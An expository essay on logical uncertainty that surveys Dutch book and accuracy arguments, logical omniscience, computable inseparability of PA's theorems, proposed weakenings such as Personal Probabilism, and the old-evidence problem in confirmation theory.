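# Logical uncertainty: the proven limits of Bayesian reasoning and the alternatives to it

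## Two kinds of uncertainty and what the Bayesian rules demand

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as a distant digit of pi, the output of a program nobody has run, or the truth of an unproved conjecture. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty that only observation can remove. Bayesian probability, the standard mathematical account of how to hold and revise uncertain beliefs, handles empirical uncertainty well but does not allow for logical uncertainty. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to accommodate logical uncertainty since at least 1950, and several theorems show that such attempts must give up some desirable property.

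*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone can know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look at the coin because thinking will not help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which she has never worked out. With enough paper, she could calculate the answer without observing anything further. In practice, people usually have some of each kind of uncertainty.

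*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates purely empirical uncertainty with Alexei, a video game player who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for every game it might be, he knows what each sequence of button presses would produce. Standard Bayesian theory describes reasoners like Alexei, but no actual person or computer is one.

Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859, and attempts to prove it failed for more than 160 years (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) gives it as a standard example of a statement that mathematicians nonetheless thought more or less likely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company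 Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The proof did not depend on any new observation of the physical world. The hypothesis had followed from accepted axioms all along, so a mathematician who gave it a 90% probability in 2015 was uncertain only about what those axioms imply.

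Such opinions also change with evidence well short of proof. In a comment on Yuan's post, David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a since-proved statement about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no common view of it until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and produced evidence for that. The evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, yet a consensus formed that both were true. Sometimes the uncertainty can even be given a numerical probability. Before anyone has tried to divide it, a large number N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number, although any particular number is either prime or not.

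### The axioms and the bets behind them

To speak of the probability of a conjecture one has to attach probabilities to sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a sentence true by the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are incompatible.

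Some authors strengthen the middle axiom to cover every logical truth, or every necessary truth. This choice determines how much mathematics the reasoner has to know. For arithmetic, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) makes the choice explicit by stating the axioms relative to a theory T. P(A) = 1 whenever T proves A, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever T proves that A and B are not both true. An assignment of probabilities between 0 and 1 that obeys these rules is *coherent* relative to T.

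It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and that any sentence T disproves has probability 0. If T proves that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) is the probability of "A or not-B" and cannot exceed 1. A coherent reasoner must also be certain of every consequence of T, however hard it is to prove. This requirement is called logical omniscience.

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and is based on betting. Suppose that someone who gives H the probability q regards q dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, and will buy or sell at that price. Suppose she gives 0.6 to "the coin landed heads" and 0.5 to "the coin did not land heads". A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets back $1 and loses ten cents however the coin landed.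 If her two probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 90 cents and collected the dollar. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by her own probabilities, that together guarantee her a loss.

The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. If someone's prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse: no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms and the bets are suitably restricted, for instance to a finite number.

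The step from these theorems to a rule of rationality is less secure. A person with incoherent prices can decline to bet. Alan Hájek also points out that such prices allow her a sure *gain* if someone offers the same bets the other way round, though he shows that the argument survives if we assume she accepts every bet that is fair or better than fair. A more important difficulty for logical uncertainty is that the bookmaker may not know which side of a bet to take. Someone who prices a ticket on an unrecognised logical truth at 50 cents will certainly lose by selling it, but only someone who has already done the mathematics can be sure of that loss. As Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara observed in 1979, the bookmaker may need to know a very complicated piece of logic, and no general procedure identifies logical truths.

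### Changing one's mind by conditioning

The axioms constrain beliefs at a single moment. For change over time the Bayesian rule is *conditioning*: on learning E, and nothing else, the reasoner replaces the old probability of H with

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The *prior* is the set of probabilities the reasoner starts with. One can think of it as spread over many possible worlds. Learning E rules out the worlds where E is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds unchanged.

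In Corfield's example, a student is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend tells her that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula has to pass that test, so "correct and passes" has probability 0.5. She gives 0.1 to "wrong, but passes anyway". The probability of a pass was therefore 0.6, and her new confidence is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This reasoning is sensible, but if the background theory settles whether the formula is right, it is impossible for a coherent reasoner, whose initial confidence would have been 0 or 1.

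Conditioning has its own betting argument, in which the bets are made at different times. The figures in Talbott's (2008) example, from *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, fit a reasoner who gives E probability 0.2 and S probability 0.5 conditional on E, but who will raise her probability for S to 0.6 if she learns E. She pays 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if E is true. She also sells, for 50 cents, a $1 ticket on S that counts only if E is true. If E is false, she loses 2 cents. If E is true, she gains 8 cents on the first ticket but loses 10 cents by buying back the second for 60 cents, so she again loses 2 cents overall.

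Two features of the formula cause trouble when it is applied to logic. It is undefined when P(E) = 0, so a reasoner who has ruled out E cannot use it to update if E turns out to be true. Conditioning also never changes a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### Proofs, algorithms and the form of a sentence

Most theorems about logical uncertainty use Peano arithmetic (PA) as their example theory. PA is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. It consists of rules for addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for all of them. A *theorem* is a sentence that PA proves, and a *refutable* sentence is one whose negation is a theorem. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, no theorem is refutable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA can neither prove nor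 refute some sentences.

PA can express claims about computer programs as well as numbers. One can code the successive states of a running program as numbers, so "this program halts and prints yes" becomes a sentence of arithmetic. If the program does halt and print yes, PA proves that sentence, because the record of the run is a finite calculation.

A quantity is *computable* if an algorithm, given any desired accuracy, always halts with an answer at least that accurate. It is *limit-computable* if an algorithm produces an endless series of guesses that approach the right value, with no guarantee at any stage of how close the current guess is. For example, to guess whether a program ever halts, one can run it, answering "no" for as long as it keeps going and switching to "yes" if it stops. The guesses change at most once and end up right, but while the answer is still "no", nobody can tell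 whether it is final. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities practically useless for this reason. They note that statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but those results come with known rates of convergence.

A Π1 sentence says that some property holds for every number n, where a finite calculation can check the property for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If a Π1 sentence is false, a finite search will find a counterexample, and PA can verify it by calculation. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, but a true one may have no proof in PA.

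A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. A search alone can neither prove nor refute it, because the pairs found cover only finitely many values of n, and failing to find the next pair may only mean that the search has not gone far enough. The truth of Π1 sentences is limit-computable, since an algorithm can guess "true" until a counterexample appears, but no algorithm's guesses eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence.

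### A sorting job that no algorithm can do

An algorithm can list the theorems of PA by working through all possible proofs, and it can list the refutable sentences in the same way. But no algorithm that halts on every sentence can put all the theorems in one pile and all the refutable sentences in the other, even if the sentences that PA leaves undecided may go in either pile. Logicians call these two sets *recursively inseparable*, or computably inseparable.

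The reason is a short argument by self-reference, adapted here from Scott Aaronson's *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*. Assume that a sorter exists. Use it to write a program Q, which takes the text of any program M and proceeds as follows:

1. Q forms the sentence "M, given its own text, answers yes".
2. Q runs the sorter on that sentence.
3. If the sentence lands on the left, Q answers no. If it lands on the right, Q answers yes.

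When Q is given its own text, it halts, because the sorter always halts. If Q answers yes, PA can prove the sentence "Q, given its own text, answers yes" by checking the finished calculation. The sorter therefore puts that sentence on the left, which makes Q answer no. If Q answers no, PA refutes the sentence, so the sorter puts it on the right, which makes Q answer yes. Both cases are contradictory, so no such sorter exists.

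Freedom over the undecided sentences makes this task easier than deciding which programs halt, though still impossible for any algorithm. Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proves that a device able to make such guesses would not in general be enough to solve the halting problem.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a system that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". If it must always halt and answer correctly on every theorem and every refutable sentence, the option to abstain gains nothing. Its "yes" answers would still separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm that always halts can do. Dropping the requirement to halt does help, because the system can then search for a proof and a disproof side by side and run forever on the undecided sentences. Adding axioms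 to PA does not help. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) sets out a stronger form of the result for every consistent theory, including PA, that has listable axioms and extends a very weak arithmetic called R. Weakening the language can help, but the theory can then express much less. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, has an algorithm that settles every sentence.

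A coherent prior over PA assigns probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, so an algorithm that computed it to within 1/4 could separate the two sets. Because the sets are computably inseparable, no coherent prior over PA is computable.

### What "provably cannot" means

A proof that Bayesian reasoning cannot do something shows that a certain list of requirements cannot all be met together. Anyone who wants to go on has to drop or weaken at least one of them. The theorem does not determine which one, and people disagree about the choice. Mercier and colleagues consider this useful because "an impossibility result clearly lays out the options for how to move forward". But they caution that in their own case, two of the three conditions, together with an assumption built into the set-up, already implied the third, so dropping only the third would have changed nothing.

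Five requirements come up repeatedly. Most are old, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace versions of them through the literature since 1950.

- The probabilities are coherent relative to a stated theory such as PA. A weaker version asks for this only in the limit of unlimited thought, which is the version that Garrabrant and colleagues' own proposal, logical induction, satisfies.
- An algorithm can compute the probabilities. Some authors settle for limit-computability.
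- The reasoner changes them by conditioning on what it learns, and in no other way.
- The reasoner learns from examples. If it has no quick way to predict far-off digits of pi, it should come to give about 10% to each of them being a 7, and if a general law keeps passing its tests, confidence in the law should grow.
- The prior gives positive probability to a rich set of hypotheses, for instance to every consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. Bayesian guarantees commonly rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the true process is somewhere in that set. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a reasoner living inside the world it studies can count on this, since it is smaller than that world and cannot store even one fully accurate description of it.

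## Betting on a distant digit of pi

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* had given Bayesian theory much of its modern form, pointed out that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He therefore thought some departures from the theory inevitable, and some even laudable. He suspected that trying to make the theory allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but said he could not prove it. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) responds by asking why the theory's postulates require her to compute the digit.

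### From "1 + 1 = 2" to every digit

The example is the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. D is the claim that this digit is 2. The reasoner in the example is coherent relative to PA.

1. A finite calculation establishes D, so PA proves D.
2. PA therefore also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then D", since an "if" sentence with a provable second half is itself provable.
3. By the rule for implications, D must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2.
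4. PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2, which therefore has probability 1.
5. So P(D) = 1, and "the sixth digit is 7" has probability 0.

The same steps work for the 10^100th digit, although nobody can carry out that calculation.

Someone who has not worked out the sixth decimal digit of pi might give 10% to each of the ten possible values, and so price a ticket paying a dollar on each value at 10 cents. The ten prices add up to a dollar, so a bookmaker gains nothing by trading the whole set with her. But the digit is 2, so he can buy only that ticket from her for 10 cents and collect a dollar. She loses 90 cents in every situation where arithmetic holds, which makes this one bet a Dutch book.

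Coherence relative to PA therefore conflicts with the requirement that a reasoner assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to a digit it has not computed. Every response to Savage has to weaken one of these two requirements.

### Which possibilities count

The philosopher Ian Hacking published a repair in the same year. A Dutch book loses money "whatever happens", and Hacking saw that the argument depends on which possibilities that phrase covers. The standard version counts only logically possible worlds. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's idea and considers several choices of which worlds to count. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses bad luck with bad reasoning. If every world that conflicts with a necessary fact were excluded, a person could be irrational merely for not knowing that Stokely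 Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man. Pettigrew thinks that counting only logically possible worlds makes the same mistake, because someone may not have reasoned long enough to exclude a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and there are finitely many primes.

Hacking's answer is to count only the worlds that are *personally possible*, meaning those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, proof or any other kind of thinking. For the bettor, ten worlds are possible, one for each value of the digit. In nine of them, the bookmaker who bought her ticket on 2 loses his 10 cents, so the bet no longer guarantees her a loss. This weaker rule still forbids her from setting ten prices that do not add up to a dollar, because the bookmaker could then profit in all ten worlds.

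Pettigrew calls the rule Personal Probabilism. Let v_w(X) be 1 if sentence X is true in world w and 0 if it is false. A person obeys the rule if one can find weights λ_w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

P(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X)

for every sentence X on which she has an opinion, where the sum runs over her personally possible worlds. De Finetti proved that prices of this form, and no others, escape a Dutch book over a given set of worlds. With the logically possible worlds in the sum, the formula gives back the ordinary axioms. With the personally possible ones, it drops coherence relative to PA and asks only for coherence relative to what the person has noticed.

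Pettigrew imagines someone with opinions on three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but she has not looked at its form. All eight combinations of truth and falsity seem possible to her, so she may assign any three probabilities, even a lower one to C than to A. When she notices that C is "A or B", only four combinations remain possible, so P(C) must be at least as large as both P(A) and P(B), and no larger than their sum. If she later learns that A and B exclude each other, the ordinary addition rule applies, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

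Conditioning cannot handle the step at which she notices the form of C, because she had no earlier opinion about that form to condition on. Pettigrew uses a generalisation called *superconditioning*, which assigns weights to the worlds so that they match her old probabilities, deletes the worlds she has excluded, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose she knows that C is "A or B" and gives A, B and C the probabilities 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. The only weights that fit are 2/12 for A and B together, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she discovers that A and B cannot both be true, she deletes the 2/12 and divides the rest by 10/12, so her new probabilities are 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. In other cases, many sets of weights fit the old probabilities, so the rule permits more than one update.

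### The same weakening for accuracy

Bayesians have another argument for the axioms, from the philosopher James Joyce, that does not involve betting. Joyce scores probabilities by their distance from the truth, for example by the squared error. He argues that a set of probabilities is irrational if some other set is more accurate in every possible world.

D, the claim that the digit is 2, is true in every logically possible world. A probability of 0.1 for D therefore has an error of 0.81 in all of them, while certainty has an error of 0, so assigning 0.1 is irrational. Suppose the worlds are instead the ten that the bettor considers possible, one for each value of the digit. Certainty of D is still better in the world where the digit is 2, but in the other nine it has an error of 1 and her 0.1 has an error of only 0.01, so neither is better in all ten.

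Predd and colleagues proved the general result in 2009 for a broad family of accuracy measures, under which anyone who holds a given probability expects that probability to score best. Over any set of worlds, no alternative to a reasoner's probabilities scores better in every world exactly when her probabilities are a weighted average of the kind in the formula above. The betting and accuracy arguments therefore support the same weaker rule once the list of worlds grows.

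In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) doubts that the accuracy argument supports omniscience. Someone who believed Fermat's last theorem without knowing of a proof would be accurate but not rational.

### Half a truth table

Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if ... then". Its table has four rows, one for each combination of truth and falsity for p and q. Suppose she has worked out only the two rows in which p is true. The formula is true in both, because it ends in "→ p".

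Suppose she thinks each row has a 1/4 probability of matching the facts about p and q. Personal Probabilism then allows her to give Peirce's law any probability from 1/2 to 1. Working out a third row raises the minimum to 3/4, and working out the fourth raises it to 1.

Half a table, however, places no limit on the probability that the formula is a *tautology*, because one F in the remaining rows would refute that. Suppose the student treats the four entries as independent tosses of a fair coin. She starts with a probability of 1/16 for "tautology", and as each row comes out T, conditioning takes her to 1/4 after two rows, 1/2 after three and 1 after four. A classmate who suspects a trick question starts with 99% on three Ts followed by an F, and 1% on four Ts. He is still at 1% after three rows, then jumps to 100% when the fourth is T. Both obey Personal Probabilism and update by conditioning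 throughout, yet after seeing the same three rows, she gives "tautology" 50% and he gives it 1%.

It matters that their possibilities include the entries in the table. Suppose they included only the eight combinations of truth values for p, q and the formula, with equal weights. Filling in the first two rows would then rule out the two combinations where p is true and the formula is false, and her probability for p would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. That change would be unjustified, because p might be "it is raining", and filling in a truth table gives no evidence about the weather.

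The bettor on pi has just as much freedom. If she knows only that the digit has exactly one of ten values, the rule lets her assign them any ten nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. She may give 10% to each, give 99% to 7, or be certain of 7 without having calculated anything.

### When a calculation is worth its cost

Hacking and Pettigrew answer the worry that a rule this weak excuses people who never reason. They use a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose someone can get information before making a decision and will update on it by conditioning. By her own present probabilities, free information never makes the expected result of her decision worse, and it improves that result if it might change her choice. If she has to give something up to get the information, she should do so when the expected gain is larger than the loss. Pettigrew applies this to calculations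 and proofs as well as observations.

This gives Savage's bettor a definite answer. Say she wins a dollar if she names the right digit. With 10% on each value, a guess is worth 10 cents to her, while an answer she has computed is worth the full dollar. She should compute the digit if that costs her less than 90 cents. The approach also fits ordinary judgements about people. A logic teacher has no excuse for doubting one of De Morgan's laws, because she can check it almost without effort, while a beginner may have to work much harder. If a being could calculate with no effort, the theorem would again require it to be logically omniscient, but not omniscient about the world, since observation would still take effort.

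But the figure of 90 cents depends on the 10% probability. A bettor who gives 99% to 7 values her guess at 99 cents and will pay no more than a penny to check it. By her own probabilities she is right not to calculate, and Personal Probabilism allows those probabilities. Good's theorem therefore shows that failing to calculate is a mistake only for people whose probabilities already make calculating look worthwhile.

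Nor can a person always tell what her own probabilities are. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a statistician who considers a point chosen at random inside a circle. An inscribed square fills 2/π of the circle's area, so that is her probability that the point falls in the square. If she knows pi only as far as 3.14159, she cannot tell whether 0.63662 dollars is a good price for a one-dollar ticket on the square. (It is very slightly too high.)

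### Measuring how incoherent someone is

Good also suggested a way to keep using ordinary Bayesian methods for mathematical questions. He imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who hides inconvenient knowledge from the statistician. In the version that Seidenfeld and colleagues work out, the Stooge picks 10^16 random points in a circle and reports only whether each one fell in a certain region, without saying that the region is the inscribed square. The statistician treats the region's share of the circle's area as an ordinary unknown quantity, θ, and starts with a uniform prior. About 63.661977% of the points fall inside, so she becomes more than 99.9% sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, and every value of θ in that range would make the sixth decimal digit of pi a 2.

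The statistician remains coherent because she does not use all the evidence the two of them have. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that someone has to design the disguise, and to do that she would have to state precisely what she does and does not know about pi.

Seidenfeld and colleagues are also dissatisfied with repairs that limit which sentences a reasoner must put in logical order. One such repair, Daniel Garber's, treats claims of logical entailment as if they were simple sentences. Under de Finetti's limit, someone who prices certain quantities is committed to prices for their sums and multiples but not for every logical compound of them. Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that actual mathematical uncertainty extends beyond such limits, and that none of these proposals includes a theory of how to make decisions. De Finetti's limit also does not help with pi, because the sixth digit is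 a constant, and a price that differs from its value is incoherent even if it is the only price the person gives. They also ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent in Hacking's version.

Their own proposal keeps de Finetti's standard and accepts that people fall short of it. Rounding probabilities to ten decimal places and rounding them to two may both make them incoherent, but not equally so. They therefore measure the degree of incoherence by dividing the loss that an opponent can guarantee by a measure of the money at risk. If that measure is the size of the stake, a price P on a constant c has a degree of incoherence of |c − P|. Giving 10% to the true claim D scores 0.9, and giving 10% to the false claim "the digit is 7" scores 0.1.

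This leads to useful advice for people who are already incoherent. Suppose someone gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, although exactly one of them must happen. She is asked to price a bet on the third outcome against the first, with all money returned if the second occurs. The usual formula for a conditional probability gives 0.4/0.7, about 0.57, and Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that using it will not increase her rate of guaranteed loss. They also show that she doesn't need the Stooge. She can start by spreading her probability over possible values of 2/π, which is incoherent because 2/π is a constant, and update on the random points by Bayes's formula. With probability 1, her opinion converges on the right value and her incoherence shrinks to zero.

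The measure is of limited use to Savage's bettor because she cannot calculate |c − P| until she knows c. It can also favor a lucky guess, since if D is true, someone who gave it 99% on a hunch scores 0.01, far better than the 0.90 of a cautious person who gave it 10%. The convergence result is more helpful, but it applies where a reasoner can keep collecting data that depend on the answer, and it does not determine what probability to start with.

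### Counting the steps of an inference

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, agree with Hacking that people should not be required to see all the consequences of what they accept, but they call the resulting principles "extremely weak". Ellery Eells had similarly complained in 1985 that Hacking's account counts a person as rational as long as she is not aware of any incoherence, however glaring. Ordinary people are not logically omniscient, but they can draw simple conclusions, and a good theory should reflect both facts.

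One approach uses *impossible worlds*, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka brought into the theory of belief in 1975. These are situations that look possible to someone but contain a hidden contradiction. If impossible worlds must obey some weaker logic, the reasoner becomes omniscient about that logic instead. If they don't have to obey any logic, she may be certain of "p and q" while giving p zero probability. A compromise would require only that each world contain the *obvious* consequences of whatever else it contains.

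Skipper and Bjerring show that this compromise fails. Suppose A implies B by a long proof, and some world contains A but not B. The proof can be broken into a chain of small, obvious steps. Since the world contains the start of the chain but not the end, at least one obvious step must fail there. So if no obvious step can fail in a world, no proof can fail there either, however long, and the reasoner is omniscient again.

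So they put no restrictions on the worlds and count steps of reasoning instead. A reasoner has a set of inference rules and can apply them up to n times. If her only rule lets her take one half of an "and" sentence, she can get from "A and B" to A in one step, but she needs two to get to A from "(A and B) and (A and B)". The probability she can give a sentence after n steps is the total probability of the worlds from which she can derive it in at most n steps. Say she gives 60% to a world that contains "if it rained, the road is wet" and "the road is not wet", and 40% to a world that contains nothing about either. At first she may give "it did not rain" zero probability, because neither world contains that sentence. One step of reasoning raises it to 60%.

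This answers Eells's complaint, since the model can represent a person who ought to have seen something only one step away. It helps the bettor much less. If the digit takes a million steps to compute and she can manage only a thousand, she cannot work it out, and the model does not restrict how she spreads her probability over the ten values. Pettigrew considers the two projects complementary. Skipper and Bjerring describe how someone arrives at a new piece of logic, and he describes how that person's probabilities should then change.

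### Omniscience as an ideal

Many Bayesians prefer to keep the axioms unchanged. They accept that no human satisfies them and regard logical omniscience as an ideal of perfect rationality. In effect, they require coherence relative to PA and deny that someone who assigns intermediate probabilities to the possible values of a digit of pi is *perfectly* rational.

Dogramaci reports an argument for this view from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and also that she is near one, but she does not conclude that she is in danger. Cherry shares the general belief but doesn't know where Kelly is, so she doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger either. Only Kelly has made a mistake, and it is a serious one. Christensen argues that a thinker who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. Nobody can meet that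 ideal, but no living player can play ideal chess either, and nobody thinks that this makes ideal chess a false ideal. Declan Smithies adds that the logical facts themselves justify everyone in believing every logical truth, so an ideal thinker would believe them all.

Dogramaci thinks the inference from Kelly's case to omniscience is too quick. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but nobody ought to care about every consequence of what they know. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's principle that people should not clutter their minds with pointless conclusions. Justification may only permit a belief, not require it. Unlike a chess player, who has to move on her turn, a believer can usually decline to form an opinion. Dogramaci also distinguishes an ideal calculator, which calculates without limit, from an ideally rational thinker.

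Savage's example puts some pressure on this reply, because his bettor has to bet money on the digit and so has every reason to be interested in it. Dogramaci can still excuse her, since his principle requires people to accept only those consequences that are simple or that they have recognised. But that leaves her without advice. The ideal of omniscience doesn't help either, because an omniscient reasoner would give each claim about the digit a probability of 0 or 1, and she doesn't know which claim should get the 1. Nor would it help her to imitate the ideal by becoming certain of one digit. With 10% on each value, her squared errors for the ten claims add up to 0.9 whichever digit is right. If she became certain of one digit, the total would be 0 if she was right and 2 if she was wrong. By her present probabilities, she would expect a total of 1.8, which is twice as bad.

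Dogramaci is equally critical of rules based on what a person has not ruled out. He targets the philosopher Robbie Williams's version, in which the relevant worlds are those that "might" be actual as far as the person is concerned. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" only 3/4. She seems to have broken the addition rule, but one can always say that she must think it might both rain and snow. If every apparent violation can be explained by adding a possibility, nobody can ever break the rule.

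Pettigrew denies that his own version is empty in this way. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and has therefore excluded every world where that fails. If some mental slip left him only 50% confident in it, he would be breaking Personal Probabilism. This is a good answer for truths that someone has already proved, but not for those she has yet to prove. Dogramaci's own rules have the same gap. He would require certainty about a sentence that a person has considered, or ought to have considered, and is in a position to know, but the bettor is not in a position to know the digit without calculating it.

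### The coin that nobody has looked at

Some people see no special problem here. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what justifies treating the 100!-th digit of pi as equally likely to be any of the ten digits, given that it has a definite value and is not random. (The number 100! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100.) The reply compared the digit to a coin that someone has tossed but not looked at. The coin has already landed, and she can find out how by leaning over to look. The reply suggested treating the effort of computing the digit like the effort of looking.

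The comparison with the coin answers the common complaint that it is absurd to give any probability to a false claim about pi, since one of the two claims about the coin is also false. But giving positive probability to a false claim about the digit is still incoherent relative to PA. Heads and tails are both consistent with everything the person accepts, whereas the false claim about the digit contradicts axioms she is certain of. To treat the two cases alike, she has to replace "consistent with what I accept" with "not yet ruled out", which is Hacking's repair.

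Ordinary bets on a coin share the weakness of that repair. The ordinary axioms allow someone to give heads a probability of 99%. Bayesians have always needed something further to arrive at 50%, such as the symmetry of the coin or a record of earlier tosses. Personal Probabilism leaves someone betting on a digit of pi with the same kind of freedom.

The two cases differ more in how evidence about one claim bears on another. A world in which the coin landed heads can be fully consistent, so it makes sense to ask what else would probably be true in it. If the 10^100th digit of pi is really 3, then a world in which it is 7 and the axioms of arithmetic hold contains a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. To avoid this, she has to let some step of the calculation fail in that world, and Personal Probabilism does not determine which. It therefore does not determine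 how much learning one theorem should change her opinion of another, unless she already had views about how the two are related.

A natural way for the bettor to fill the gap is to count how often each value occurs among the known digits of pi and expect the same frequencies among the digits she cannot compute. Coherence does not require this inductive rule, and she has no guarantee that it is right. When Yuan wrote in 2016, it was a wide open problem whether the digits of pi are evenly distributed in the long run, although he reports that logical inductors eventually assign a probability of about 10% to each value.

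## Mercury's orbit and evidence already known

The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesian theory has trouble outside mathematics too, in describing how observations support scientific theories. *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1980) uses the planet Mercury as one of its examples. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, moves a little further round with each orbit. In the mid-nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that the perihelion moves slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of general relativity accounts for the extra movement. Physicists found this argument very forceful, and Glymour conjectures that the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919 without it. Copernicus and Newton had also argued from old facts, Copernicus from observations made over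 thousands of years and Newton from two of Kepler's laws.

### Why a known fact seems to confirm nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives a common Bayesian definition, on which E confirms H to the degree

P(H | E) − P(H).

Let H be general relativity and E the extra movement of Mercury's perihelion. Suppose first that someone does not know whether E occurs. She gives E probability 0.2 and H probability 0.1, and she knows that H entails E. "H and E" then has the same probability as H, so P(H | E) is 0.1/0.2, and observing E would raise her confidence in relativity from 10% to 50%.

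But the physicists of 1915 already knew about Mercury:

1. P(E) = 1, so P(not E) = 0.
2. "H and not E" cannot be more probable than "not E", so it also has probability 0.
3. P(H) is the sum of P(H and E) and P(H and not E), so it equals P(H and E).
4. P(H | E) = P(H and E)/P(E) = P(H).

The degree of confirmation is therefore zero, whatever H is. Allowing for slight uncertainty about the observation hardly changes this. If P(E) is 0.99 and relativity entails E, observing E raises the probability of relativity from 10% to about 10.1%.

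### What Einstein learned in 1915

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes two problems. The first is to explain how thinking about Mercury's orbit in 1915 could raise a physicist's confidence in general relativity. The second is to explain why the orbit still counts as evidence today, when it no longer changes the confidence of anyone who knows the theory.

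What Einstein newly learned in 1915 was that H entails E, and he learned it by calculating from his equations, without further observation. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as she thought of the theory. Garber accepts that real people sometimes know such an entailment from the start. If someone designs a theory to account for E and already knows that it will, the fit should not raise her confidence later. The difficult case is a theory that someone devises without E in mind and only afterwards connects with E.

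Five claims cannot all be true:

- A discovery supports a theory only if conditioning on it raises the theory's probability.
- The relevant probabilities are the ones the scientist actually has at the time.
- She is already certain of E.
- She is logically omniscient.
- Showing that relativity entails E properly raised confidence in relativity.

Given the third and fourth claims, both E and "H entails E" already have probability 1, so conditioning on them changes no probabilities. This defeats the Bayesian account that measures support by changes in an omniscient scientist's actual probabilities, but not accounts that give up omniscience, as Garber's does, or that use probabilities other than her actual ones. Glymour wrote that none of his arguments was decisive against the Bayesian scheme.

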